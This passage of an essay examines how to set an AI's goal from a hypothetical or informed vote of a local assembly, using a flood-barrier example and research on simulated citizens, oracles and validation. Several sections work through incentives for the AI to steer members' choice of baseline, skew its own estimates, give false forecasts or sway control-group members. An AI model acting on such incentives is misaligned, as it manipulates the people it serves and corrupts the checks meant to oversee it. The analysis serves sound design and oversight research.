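Economists have a similar problem when people's choices depend on things that standard theory says shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question. A common response is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes, reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly, and judge policies by those. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this approach, arguing that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

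A comment under the LessWrong post proposes something similar for AI. The AI would model how a person makes decisions, separate the person's ultimate values from their beliefs, replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. This works well for someone who is about to drink a glass of bleach thinking it is water. The commenter admits that getting consistent values out of an accurate model of a real person would be much harder.

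Suppose 55 of 100 residents support a barrier when told that it "protects 90 homes in every 100", but only 45 do when told that it "leaves 10 homes in every 100 to flood". At least ten residents give different answers about the same barrier. They could become consistent by settling on either answer, so consistency alone doesn't determine which one they should choose. Nothing in the survey suggests that they have a rational self beneath their mistakes that would know.

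*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is about how people reason, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that purification can rely on structural rationality and doesn't have to assume an inner agent. That may answer the complaint about psychology. But in the invented survey, each resident's attitudes could fit together whichever answer they settled on, so the designers would still have to choose.

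Real systems that learn people's preferences have trouble even with simpler cases. Carroll and colleagues note that such methods mix up preferences with beliefs, moods and errors, which can make a weak chess player look as if they are trying to lose. They group Yudkowsky's proposal with methods for correcting cognitive biases, because both favour one version of what the person wants. They see nothing wrong with this if it leads to good behaviour, but say that choosing which version to favour requires a value judgement.

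### Lukes on real interests

The political theorist Steven Lukes used a hypothetical choice to identify domination. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that the most effective form of power stops people from forming grievances. Detecting it requires comparing what people say they want with their *real interests*, which Lukes identified with what they would choose if they were relatively free from that power.

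Lukes's main example came from Matthew Crenson's research on two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and dominated, did not act until 1962. Lukes thought it reasonable to assume that the people of Gary would rather not have been poisoned.

Like the no-AI target, his method removes a powerful influence, but he chose that influence because he thought it was harming people. This looks circular, because whether the company has power over the residents depends on whether it acts against their interests, and their interests depend on what they would choose without its power. The circularity hardly matters in Gary's case, because almost nobody wants to breathe poisoned air and a similar city next door took action on its air pollution. The choice between a barrier and grants is much less clear, since well-informed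 people could reasonably prefer either. In a later edition, Lukes accepted that what counts as a real interest depends partly on the purpose and framework of the person giving the explanation.

### Which facts count as knowledge

Political scientists who model an informed public measure knowledge with a quiz, so they don't have to define anyone's real interests. But someone has to write the questions, and the political scientist Arthur Lupia, whom Ahlstrom-Vij quotes, complains that they reflect the worldview of "a select set of academics, journalists, and politicos". Lupia considers it elitist to assume that the answers are just as valuable to citizens with very different responsibilities.

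Ahlstrom-Vij answers that better-off people score higher, as we would expect if the questions indicate wider political knowledge, because such knowledge is a resource. But this evidence fits Lupia's complaint equally well, since a quiz based on the concerns of better-off people would also give them higher scores.

His better answer is that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. The exact mix of questions should then make little difference, and tests with as few as five questions perform about as well as longer ones. This argument is plausible for national politics but less so for a flood barrier, because some residents know about the river from living beside it and others know about the town's finances from working with them.

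Suppose the quiz in the invented poll of 100 residents was about the river's flood record, and a second quiz covers construction costs and the town's budget. In group X, 50 per cent of high scorers on the second quiz support the barrier, compared with 70 per cent for the first quiz. The figure for group Y is 40 per cent for both quizzes.

| Quiz | Informed support in X (60 residents) | Informed support in Y (40 residents) | Total |
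|---|---|---|---|
| Flood record | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| Costs and budget | 30 | 16 | 46 |

The barrier has majority support among informed residents if being informed means knowing the flood record, but not if it means knowing the costs. The residents' answers about the barrier are the same in both cases. If the designers average the two results and give the flood record a weight of *w*, informed support is 46 + 12*w* percent, so the barrier has a majority whenever *w* is more than one third. The survey results don't determine what the weight should be. The designers could ask both sets of questions and count only people who did well on both as informed, but someone could then ask for a third quiz, perhaps on what happens to families after they relocate.

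Ahlstrom-Vij considers the objection that quizzes measure technical knowledge and ignore what people learn from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry or to face racism. He answers that this kind of knowledge tends to go with income, ethnicity and similar characteristics, which his model holds constant. The model in effect estimates what people would want if they gained technical knowledge and kept the experience they already have. This preserves what poor people know from experience, but it doesn't show what rich people would want if they knew it too. A model that raised both kinds of knowledge to the maximum might give different results.

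People's enthusiasm for a method may also depend on its results. In *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, Caplan calls himself a big fan of this research and says that its results tend to be more libertarian than actual public opinion. He then asks whether the same method should apply to shopping, where it might show that better-informed people would put more money into index funds. He has no objection in principle but recommends caution. Even if the average person would buy something different after learning more, many individuals might not, and differences that a statistician treats as error may be people's own tastes. Anyone who would accept the method for elections but not for shopping, or the reverse, has to explain the difference.

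### Letting the group choose its own baseline

The designers could avoid imposing their own baseline by letting the assembly choose one, but someone would have to explain the options. Suppose the AI explains the four ways of removing its influence, the members pick one, and the AI can find out the result of the hypothetical vote before it starts work. Its expected score is then about 6.0 if they choose the baseline where the AI is off for a year and about 10.0 if they choose the one with a rival's AI. It could gain almost 4 points by steering them from the first to the second, compared with the 2.4 points it could gain by slanting its briefing when the actual vote set its goal. The no-AI target removed the AI's incentive to steer the vote on flood defences, but the AI now has an incentive to steer the vote on the baseline.

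The designers could instead ask which baseline the members would have chosen without the AI, but they would need another baseline to answer that. They also can't rely on what the members in each baseline would choose. Members who had learned about floods from their research staff might choose the baseline where the staff inform them, while members used to a rival's AI might choose the one with that AI. Both baselines would then be acceptable to their own members, so the designers couldn't use that test to decide between them. If the AI took over the staff's work, it might even persuade members to distrust every baseline without it.

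In practice, the assembly could stop the regress by hearing from people who disagree about flood defences, then choosing a baseline before the AI starts work. Whoever informed the members earlier would still influence their choice. That seems acceptable, since any constitution begins with a decision that its own rules didn't govern. It would be harder to accept if one newspaper owner had supplied most of the information.

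### Acting only when every version of the group would approve

Acting only where the baselines agree, as with the flood sirens, would spare the designers the choice between them. Carroll and colleagues' condition of *unambiguous desirability* makes this idea precise for changing preferences. A policy π meets it if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ.

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, as scored by a person in state of mind θ. If several policies pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one state of mind without becoming worse for another.

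Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Only one of them, unambiguous desirability, rules out every case where at least one possible version of the person would have preferred the AI to do nothing. But it can also rule out nearly everything else the AI might do, including any nudge for Diana.

We can treat each baseline as producing a different version of the assembly's members. The barrier is rejected if even one version would rather not have it, and the same goes for grants. A campaigner who wants the AI to do nothing therefore only needs to get one hostile baseline accepted as reasonable, so people end up arguing about which baselines to list instead of about values.

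Doing nothing also has consequences. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious flood each year, the chance of at least one in five years is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

Residents on the riverbank would bear most of that risk while the AI waited for every version of the assembly to agree, so the rule favours people who can safely wait. Carroll and colleagues recognise that the rule may be too cautious, and suggest that if no action passes, people should reconsider whether to build the system at all. But not building the AI wouldn't protect the riverbank either. The actual members could still vote on flood defences themselves, so the rule is much easier to defend if the AI leaves disputed questions to them than if it blocks action until the rule is met.

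### Making the choice in public

The designers could instead acknowledge the value choice openly and give their reasons. They might say they exclude the AI's influence because the AI gains from the result, and keep the newspaper's because people can judge its owner for themselves. Or they might say they tell the imagined voters about the fault because nobody should get a failing barrier through ignorance. People could then see these reasons and dispute them.

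The criticism refutes any claim that aiming at a hypothetical decision carries out people's values without adding to them. An official who announces that "informed residents want the barrier" is hiding the choice of quiz if the result came from the quiz about the flood record and the other quiz would have reversed it. Designers who call the no-AI vote the members' natural opinion are also hiding a choice. The criticism doesn't rule out a baseline that comes with a public reason for preferring it, though it may show that the reason is weak.

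Publishing a reason for the baseline isn't much use if the designers picked the baseline for its result and thought of the reason later. So, like the organisers of Sobel's ice-cream test, they should choose the quiz and the briefing before they know how either affects support for the barrier. They should also publish the results under the main alternatives. If residents learn that support is 58 per cent with one quiz and 46 per cent with the other, they can judge how much the choice of quiz matters.

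Openness doesn't prevent a majority from choosing badly. Uphill residents could openly outvote those on the riverbank and adopt a quiz that ignores the flood record. Some reasons are easier to accept before anyone knows who will benefit. For example, people who want the barrier and people who want grants could both agree that an AI shouldn't choose its own instructions. It is hard to think of a similar reason for giving the flood record more or less than a third of the weight, so the designers should probably report both figures and let the members decide.

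## Whether the hypothetical decision can be estimated and checked

Once the designers have chosen a baseline and published their reasons for it, they still have to estimate how the members would have voted under it. They can never check that estimate against a real result, as an election forecaster can, because the vote without the AI never takes place. After the AI has briefed the members, switching it off and repeating the debate and vote wouldn't help, because the members would remember what it told them.

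Even if the vote has a definite probability, the designers have to estimate it from something they can observe. They could use a poll from before the AI arrived, which is free of its influence but goes out of date. They could ask people who haven't had the briefing, though these people may differ in other ways from those who have. A statistical model or simulation can produce an estimate for almost any question, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how people think. The informed vote is easier to study, because researchers can inform a sample of people and see how they vote.

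### Two estimates from the same people

In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) estimated the opinions of a better-informed public by regression and by a deliberative poll, using the same respondents. The estimates were broadly similar. Under both methods, knowledge strongly affected what individuals wanted, but many of the effects cancelled out, so collective opinion usually moved modestly, though it moved substantially on a significant minority of issues.

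This agreement is some evidence for the estimates because the methods have different weaknesses. A regression can mistake the effect of a trait that informed people share, such as living on the riverbank, for an effect of knowledge. A deliberative poll avoids that mistake by informing people who were uninformed, but its participants may be reacting to a persuasive neighbour rather than to the information. If either problem were large, we would expect the two estimates to differ more often.

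But the methods could still share errors. If the respondents didn't resemble the public, both estimates would be off. If the usual answer is "not much change", the methods can also agree often without being accurate. And broad similarity isn't enough when a vote is close. In the invented poll of residents, the regression estimated informed support for the barrier at 58 per cent. A deliberative poll that found 49 per cent might count as broadly similar, but the barrier would lose the vote.

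When political scientists have corrected for other differences between informed and uninformed people, the estimated effect of information has often shrunk to between a quarter and a half of its original size. In the invented poll, an effect that size would put informed support between about 48 and 52 per cent.

### An assembly made of language models

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, whereas a language model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, built a *simulated assembly*, a set of language-model agents with citizens' profiles, and used its votes to change another model's preferences. They went through four steps:

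1. They drew profiles from United States census data, including age, occupation, income and state, and made each person a Democrat or a Republican at random.
2. For each question, they gave six profiles to a language model and had it choose between two outcomes as each of those people would. One possible outcome was a national carbon tax.
3. They used the share of votes for an outcome as its target probability. If four of the six chose the carbon tax, the target was 0.67.
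4. They trained a smaller model until its own probability of choosing each outcome was close to the target.

The researchers set aside about a fifth of their 12,746 questions for testing. On these, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Its political bias also visibly decreased.

The experiment shows that designers can give a model an assembly's preferences and that these carry over to new questions. It doesn't show that the preferences belong to any real public, because the 90.6 per cent figure comes from comparing one language model with another. The simulated citizens also voted without discussing anything. Six votes are also very few, since six random voters from an evenly divided public will split at least five to one about 22 per cent of the time, which would teach the model a strong preference that the public doesn't have.

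Designers who want only the vote shares may not need simulated citizens. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked a model to answer 84 policy questions as individual members of 20 demographic groups. They also asked it directly how each group's answers would be distributed. The direct estimate was closer to the results of a large real survey in 77.3 per cent of cases, partly because the simulated individuals were too alike.

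Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data may have included summaries of the survey results. Its success on published surveys is therefore weaker evidence that it can predict hypothetical votes, which have no published results.

### Simulated citizens compared with real ones

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, compared simulated citizens with a real public. They gave six language models the profiles of 640 invented Koreans and had the models answer as each person, choosing between two positions on each of eight questions. The questions came from national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. The average gap between the simulated and real answers was 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

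GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study, predicted the wrong majority on three of the eight questions. On another question, nearly all its simulated citizens preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61 per cent of real respondents. The models were also poor at predicting which demographic groups would support a position more. The best model correctly identified the more supportive group in 51 of 110 comparisons.

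A profile with four demographic facts reduced GPT-6-sol's average gap from 41 points to 30. Adding a life story did not reduce it further, and the gap was 31 points.

The researchers then put the agents in rooms of six, three on each side, for three rounds of debate. The transcripts looked like good deliberation. Agents responded to one another and gave reasons for both sides, and 41 to 50 per cent of them changed position, depending on the model.

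In a second version, each agent could see only its own earlier statements, and between 39 and 44 per cent still changed position. In five of the six models, the average number of agents on each side at the end differed by less than half an agent from the average in the debates. The other participants affected some rooms, but most of the changes in position didn't depend on hearing them. A one-line reminder of each agent's starting position cut the share of GPT-6-sol agents who changed sides from about half to almost none.

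An assembly that read only the transcripts could easily conclude that the agents had persuaded one another when they had not. Jang and colleagues had other models score the debates for qualities such as justification and respect, and debates where no agent changed sides scored about as high as those where many did.

### The Shin-Kori poll

Jang and colleagues also tried to reproduce a real deliberative poll. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built 498 agents for each model from real respondents' records, matching the panel's initial opinions, sexes and ages. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six.

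The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
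| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction, while all six simulations ended with majorities for halting it. An AI that took its goal from any of these simulations would have abandoned reactors that the panel wanted to finish.

The simulations missed the final figure by between 10 and 29 points. Assuming that the panel's initial split would never change would have missed it by 2.2 points. That assumption would not have captured the fall in undecided panel members from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent, but the people who made up their minds barely changed the balance between the two sides.

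The six models all picked the same wrong winner. Language models learn from similar text, so they can easily share a bias. Running more of them therefore doesn't give designers the kind of independent check that Sturgis had.

All six models correctly named the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked about it directly, so ignorance of the real outcome doesn't explain the failure. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the real result.

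The agents also gave little weight to what other participants said. Jang and colleagues showed them an argument against their position and varied its supposed source. Between 81 and 93 per cent of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous statement, compared with between 10 and 57 per cent when it was labelled as another participant's. Telling agents what their real counterparts had answered at the start moved the final results closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents took whichever side they were given.

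This was one poll, and the simulation was much less detailed than the real event, which included a three-day session with expert presentations and moderators. Each agent had only five facts about the person it represented, besides any opinion it was given, and the researchers ran the models with reasoning turned off. Richer profiles and stronger models might do better. But designers who rely on a simulation need evidence that it does better, because using the ones Jang and colleagues tested would have been worse than using none.

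### Predicting how people change their minds

A simulation can match people's current opinions and still mispredict how they would respond to new information. Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, using data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 voters. They gave simulated participants the same balanced briefing as the real ones and compared how the two groups' opinions changed.

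On questions about how honest and sensible the other party's supporters were, the real participants' hostility fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. Hostility rose by 0.50 among GPT-5.1's simulated voters and barely changed among DeepSeek V3's. With three other models, it fell by five to seven times as much as among the real participants.

Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. In both models they tested this way, simulated voters' hostility fell by 0.75, more than three times the drop that deliberation produced in the real participants. Without the test using unrelated articles, someone could have mistaken the fall in hostility for an effect of being informed.

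Designers might try to get closer to informed opinion by asking a model what would be good for voters instead of what they would say. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared these instructions using 100 invented American voters. As a "delegate", the model predicted how each person would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated how well a yes or no vote would serve the person in the short and long term. In one version, the researchers combined these estimates as

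*U* = α · *u*(short) + (1 − α) · *u*(long),

where α is the weight on short-term interests, and counted the option with the higher total as the person's vote.

On contested issues, giving more weight to long-term interests moved the votes towards the model's default answer, the one it gave without any voter profile. With GPT-4o, agreement with the default rose from 63 to 83 per cent. Across the four models, average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. Agreement with the default rose most for Republican profiles, from 19 to nearly 62 per cent, and fell slightly for Democratic ones.

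Trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. The models' default answers matched the experts' on every one of those subjects, so we can't tell whether the simulated voters had become better informed, which would support the informed target, or had just taken on the model's opinions. On immigration, where there is no expert consensus, the second explanation seems more likely.

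### An AI that estimates its own absence

The assembly's AI may know more about the members than anyone else does, so the designers might ask it to estimate how they would have voted without it. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the AI has no reason to get the estimate wrong, because its score depends on the hypothetical vote itself. But nobody can look up that vote when scoring the AI. If the designers score the AI against an estimate it supplies, it can influence its own goal again.

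In the earlier example, where the unaided members had a 70 per cent chance of choosing the barrier, an AI that always identified their choice correctly had an expected score of 7.2. Now suppose another version mistakes one in ten barrier votes for votes for grants. If the designers score it against its own estimates, it gets

0.63 × 6 + 0.37 × 10 = 7.48.

Scored against the true hypothetical votes, it would get only

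0.63 × 6 + 0.30 × 10 = 6.78,

because it earns nothing when it pays grants that the members wouldn't have chosen. Scoring the AI against its own estimates therefore turns a costly mistake into a profitable one. Training tends to keep whatever behaviour scores well, so it could produce an AI whose errors favour the easier goal, even if no version of the AI ever set out to deceive anyone.

The designers could have a separate system make the estimate, one that gains nothing from either result. That removes the motive to skew the estimate, but after a few years nearly all the system's data on the members would come from people the AI has already briefed. Suppose, as before, that the AI's reports have lowered expected support for the barrier from 52 votes to 46. A system trained on the members' recent statements will probably predict 46. To predict 52, it would need an estimate of how much the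 AI had influenced them, which is what the designers wanted to find out.

Language models also carry AI influence from their training text, which increasingly includes writing by AI systems and by people who have consulted them. If the assembly's AI and the estimating system favour the same opinions, the real members may drift towards those opinions while the simulated "unaided" members hold them from the start. The two votes would then match, and the AI would appear to have had no influence.

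### Forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to reward an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, for honest forecasts. In a few randomly chosen cases, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer for accuracy. In all other cases, people read the answer and the oracle scores zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes this as alternating between a "read mode" and a "reward mode".

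The oracle's reward is

*R* = *I* · *S*(*F*, *o*).

Here *I* is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if people read it, *F* is the quantity being predicted, and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest average score to an honest forecast. One example is −(*F* − *o*)², which gives a lower score the further the answer is from the true value. Because the oracle can receive a reward only when nobody reads its answer, what readers do with the answer can't increase that reward.

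Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company earned 7.8. The network learned to predict profits perfectly when nobody saw its forecasts, but its published forecasts remained wrong.

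*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) presents this as a flaw, because anyone who has read the answer is no longer in the world it describes. That is a good objection if an investor wants to know next year's profits. But designers who want the no-AI target are asking about the world in which nobody hears from the AI, so this answer is the right one for them.

The assembly could use a similar scheme. Before each debate, a forecaster would predict in writing how the members would vote without the AI's briefing. A lottery would then cancel the briefing in, say, one debate in ten. The actual votes in those debates would show whether the forecasts were right.

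The forecaster shouldn't be the AI that carries out the decisions. Suppose that AI knows the members would choose the barrier but considers forecasting that they would choose grants. In the nine out of ten debates that have a briefing, the false forecast would set the AI's goal and gain it 4 points. To deter lying, the penalty in the tenth debate would have to exceed 0.9 × 4 / 0.1 = 36 points. A separate forecaster that earns points only for accuracy doesn't need such a large penalty.

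Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle might account for this and predict what will happen once people have read the second answer. Assembly members could easily cause the same problem if the lottery cancels their briefing and they ask the chatbots on their phones about flood barriers. They would then be voting with a different AI's help.

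### Keeping some people away from the AI

Researchers can use comparison groups to measure an AI's influence without relying on the AI's account of it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models. About three quarters discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls among people who discussed the proposals, but not among those who talked about travel.

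This makes it unlikely that answering the survey twice, or just chatting with an AI, caused the pattern. But unlike deliberation in the original polls, the AI conversations didn't narrow partisan differences. The comparison group had also just used a chatbot, to talk about travel, so the experiment measured only what a conversation about policy adds. That is much narrower than the difference between a society with AI and one without it.

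For the assembly, the simplest comparison would be to leave 20 of the 100 members unbriefed and see how they vote. With so few people, the result would typically be off by about 10 percentage points by chance, so it couldn't show whether the barrier would have won by 52 to 48. A random sample of about 2,400 residents would reduce the margin of error to 2 points. But residents aren't members, and they might answer a survey differently from how they would vote if they had to defend the decision afterwards.

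Leakage between the groups is harder to fix than chance error. The 20 unbriefed members sit in the same debate as the other 80 and hear them repeat what the AI said. Suppose the briefing lowers support for the barrier from 52 to 42 per cent among those who receive it, and half the effect reaches the others. Support among the unbriefed members will then be 47 per cent, and the designers will wrongly conclude that the barrier would have lost without the AI. They would see the same figures, 47 and 42, if there were no leakage and unaided support really were 47 per cent, so they cannot tell from the two results which is true.

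Leakage also gives the AI a new way to influence its goal. Its briefings can't alter the hypothetical vote, but they can indirectly sway the unbriefed members whose votes are used to estimate it. If those votes set the AI's goal, the AI has an incentive to give the other 80 members a catchy argument to repeat in the corridor.

Separating the groups would help. The designers could, for example, withhold the AI from half the region's towns. But towns differ in their rivers and politics, so the designers would need many of them. The towns without the AI would also be making real decisions with less information, and one of them might build a barrier that fails. Advisory votes would avoid that risk, but people may think less carefully when nothing depends on the result.

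How hard the hypothetical decision is to check also depends on the baseline. Cancelling one briefing is easy and shows how members vote in one debate without the AI's input. Learning how they would vote after a year without it takes a year. No experiment that starts now can show how this assembly would have voted if nobody had ever built the AI.

### What a convincing validation would measure

A good test would compare sealed forecasts with real votes by people who hadn't received the AI's briefing. The motions should be chosen at random, so that nobody can limit the test to easy ones. The votes should take place after the forecaster's training ends, so that it can't have learned the results.

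Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of forecasting skill. If 90 motions in 100 pass comfortably, a forecaster that always predicts success is right 90 times. The designers should report close votes separately and compare the forecasts with simple methods, such as assuming that members will vote as they did last time. The Shin-Kori simulations would have done much worse than such methods.

For the informed target, the forecaster should predict the results of deliberative polls before they take place, including how far opinion will move and in which groups. Researchers should also run the simulation with an irrelevant briefing and with agents that can't see one another. If the results hardly change, the simulation isn't showing the effect of information or discussion. The polls would need to be current. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their experiment because the relevant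 information had changed in the few years since the last poll.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a forecaster gets 15 of 100 votes wrong, and 12 of those errors favour the option that the assembly's AI could deliver more easily. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance of 12 or more favouring that option would be less than 2 per cent. A forecaster that makes 20 errors, split evenly between the two directions, might be safer to use.

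The designers also need to know whether the forecaster's probabilities are right. When it gives the barrier-like option a 70 per cent chance, that option should win about 70 per cent of the time. Measuring that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 84 votes. At ten cancelled briefings a year, this would take more than eight years, by which time the assembly will have different members and probably a different AI. Several assemblies could finish sooner by pooling their results, provided their members respond to briefings in similar ways.

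Passing all these tests would show only that a forecaster can predict how members vote when the AI is silent in one debate. An assembly that wants a no-AI target it can check therefore has to use such votes as its baseline, even though what the AI told members earlier may still influence them.
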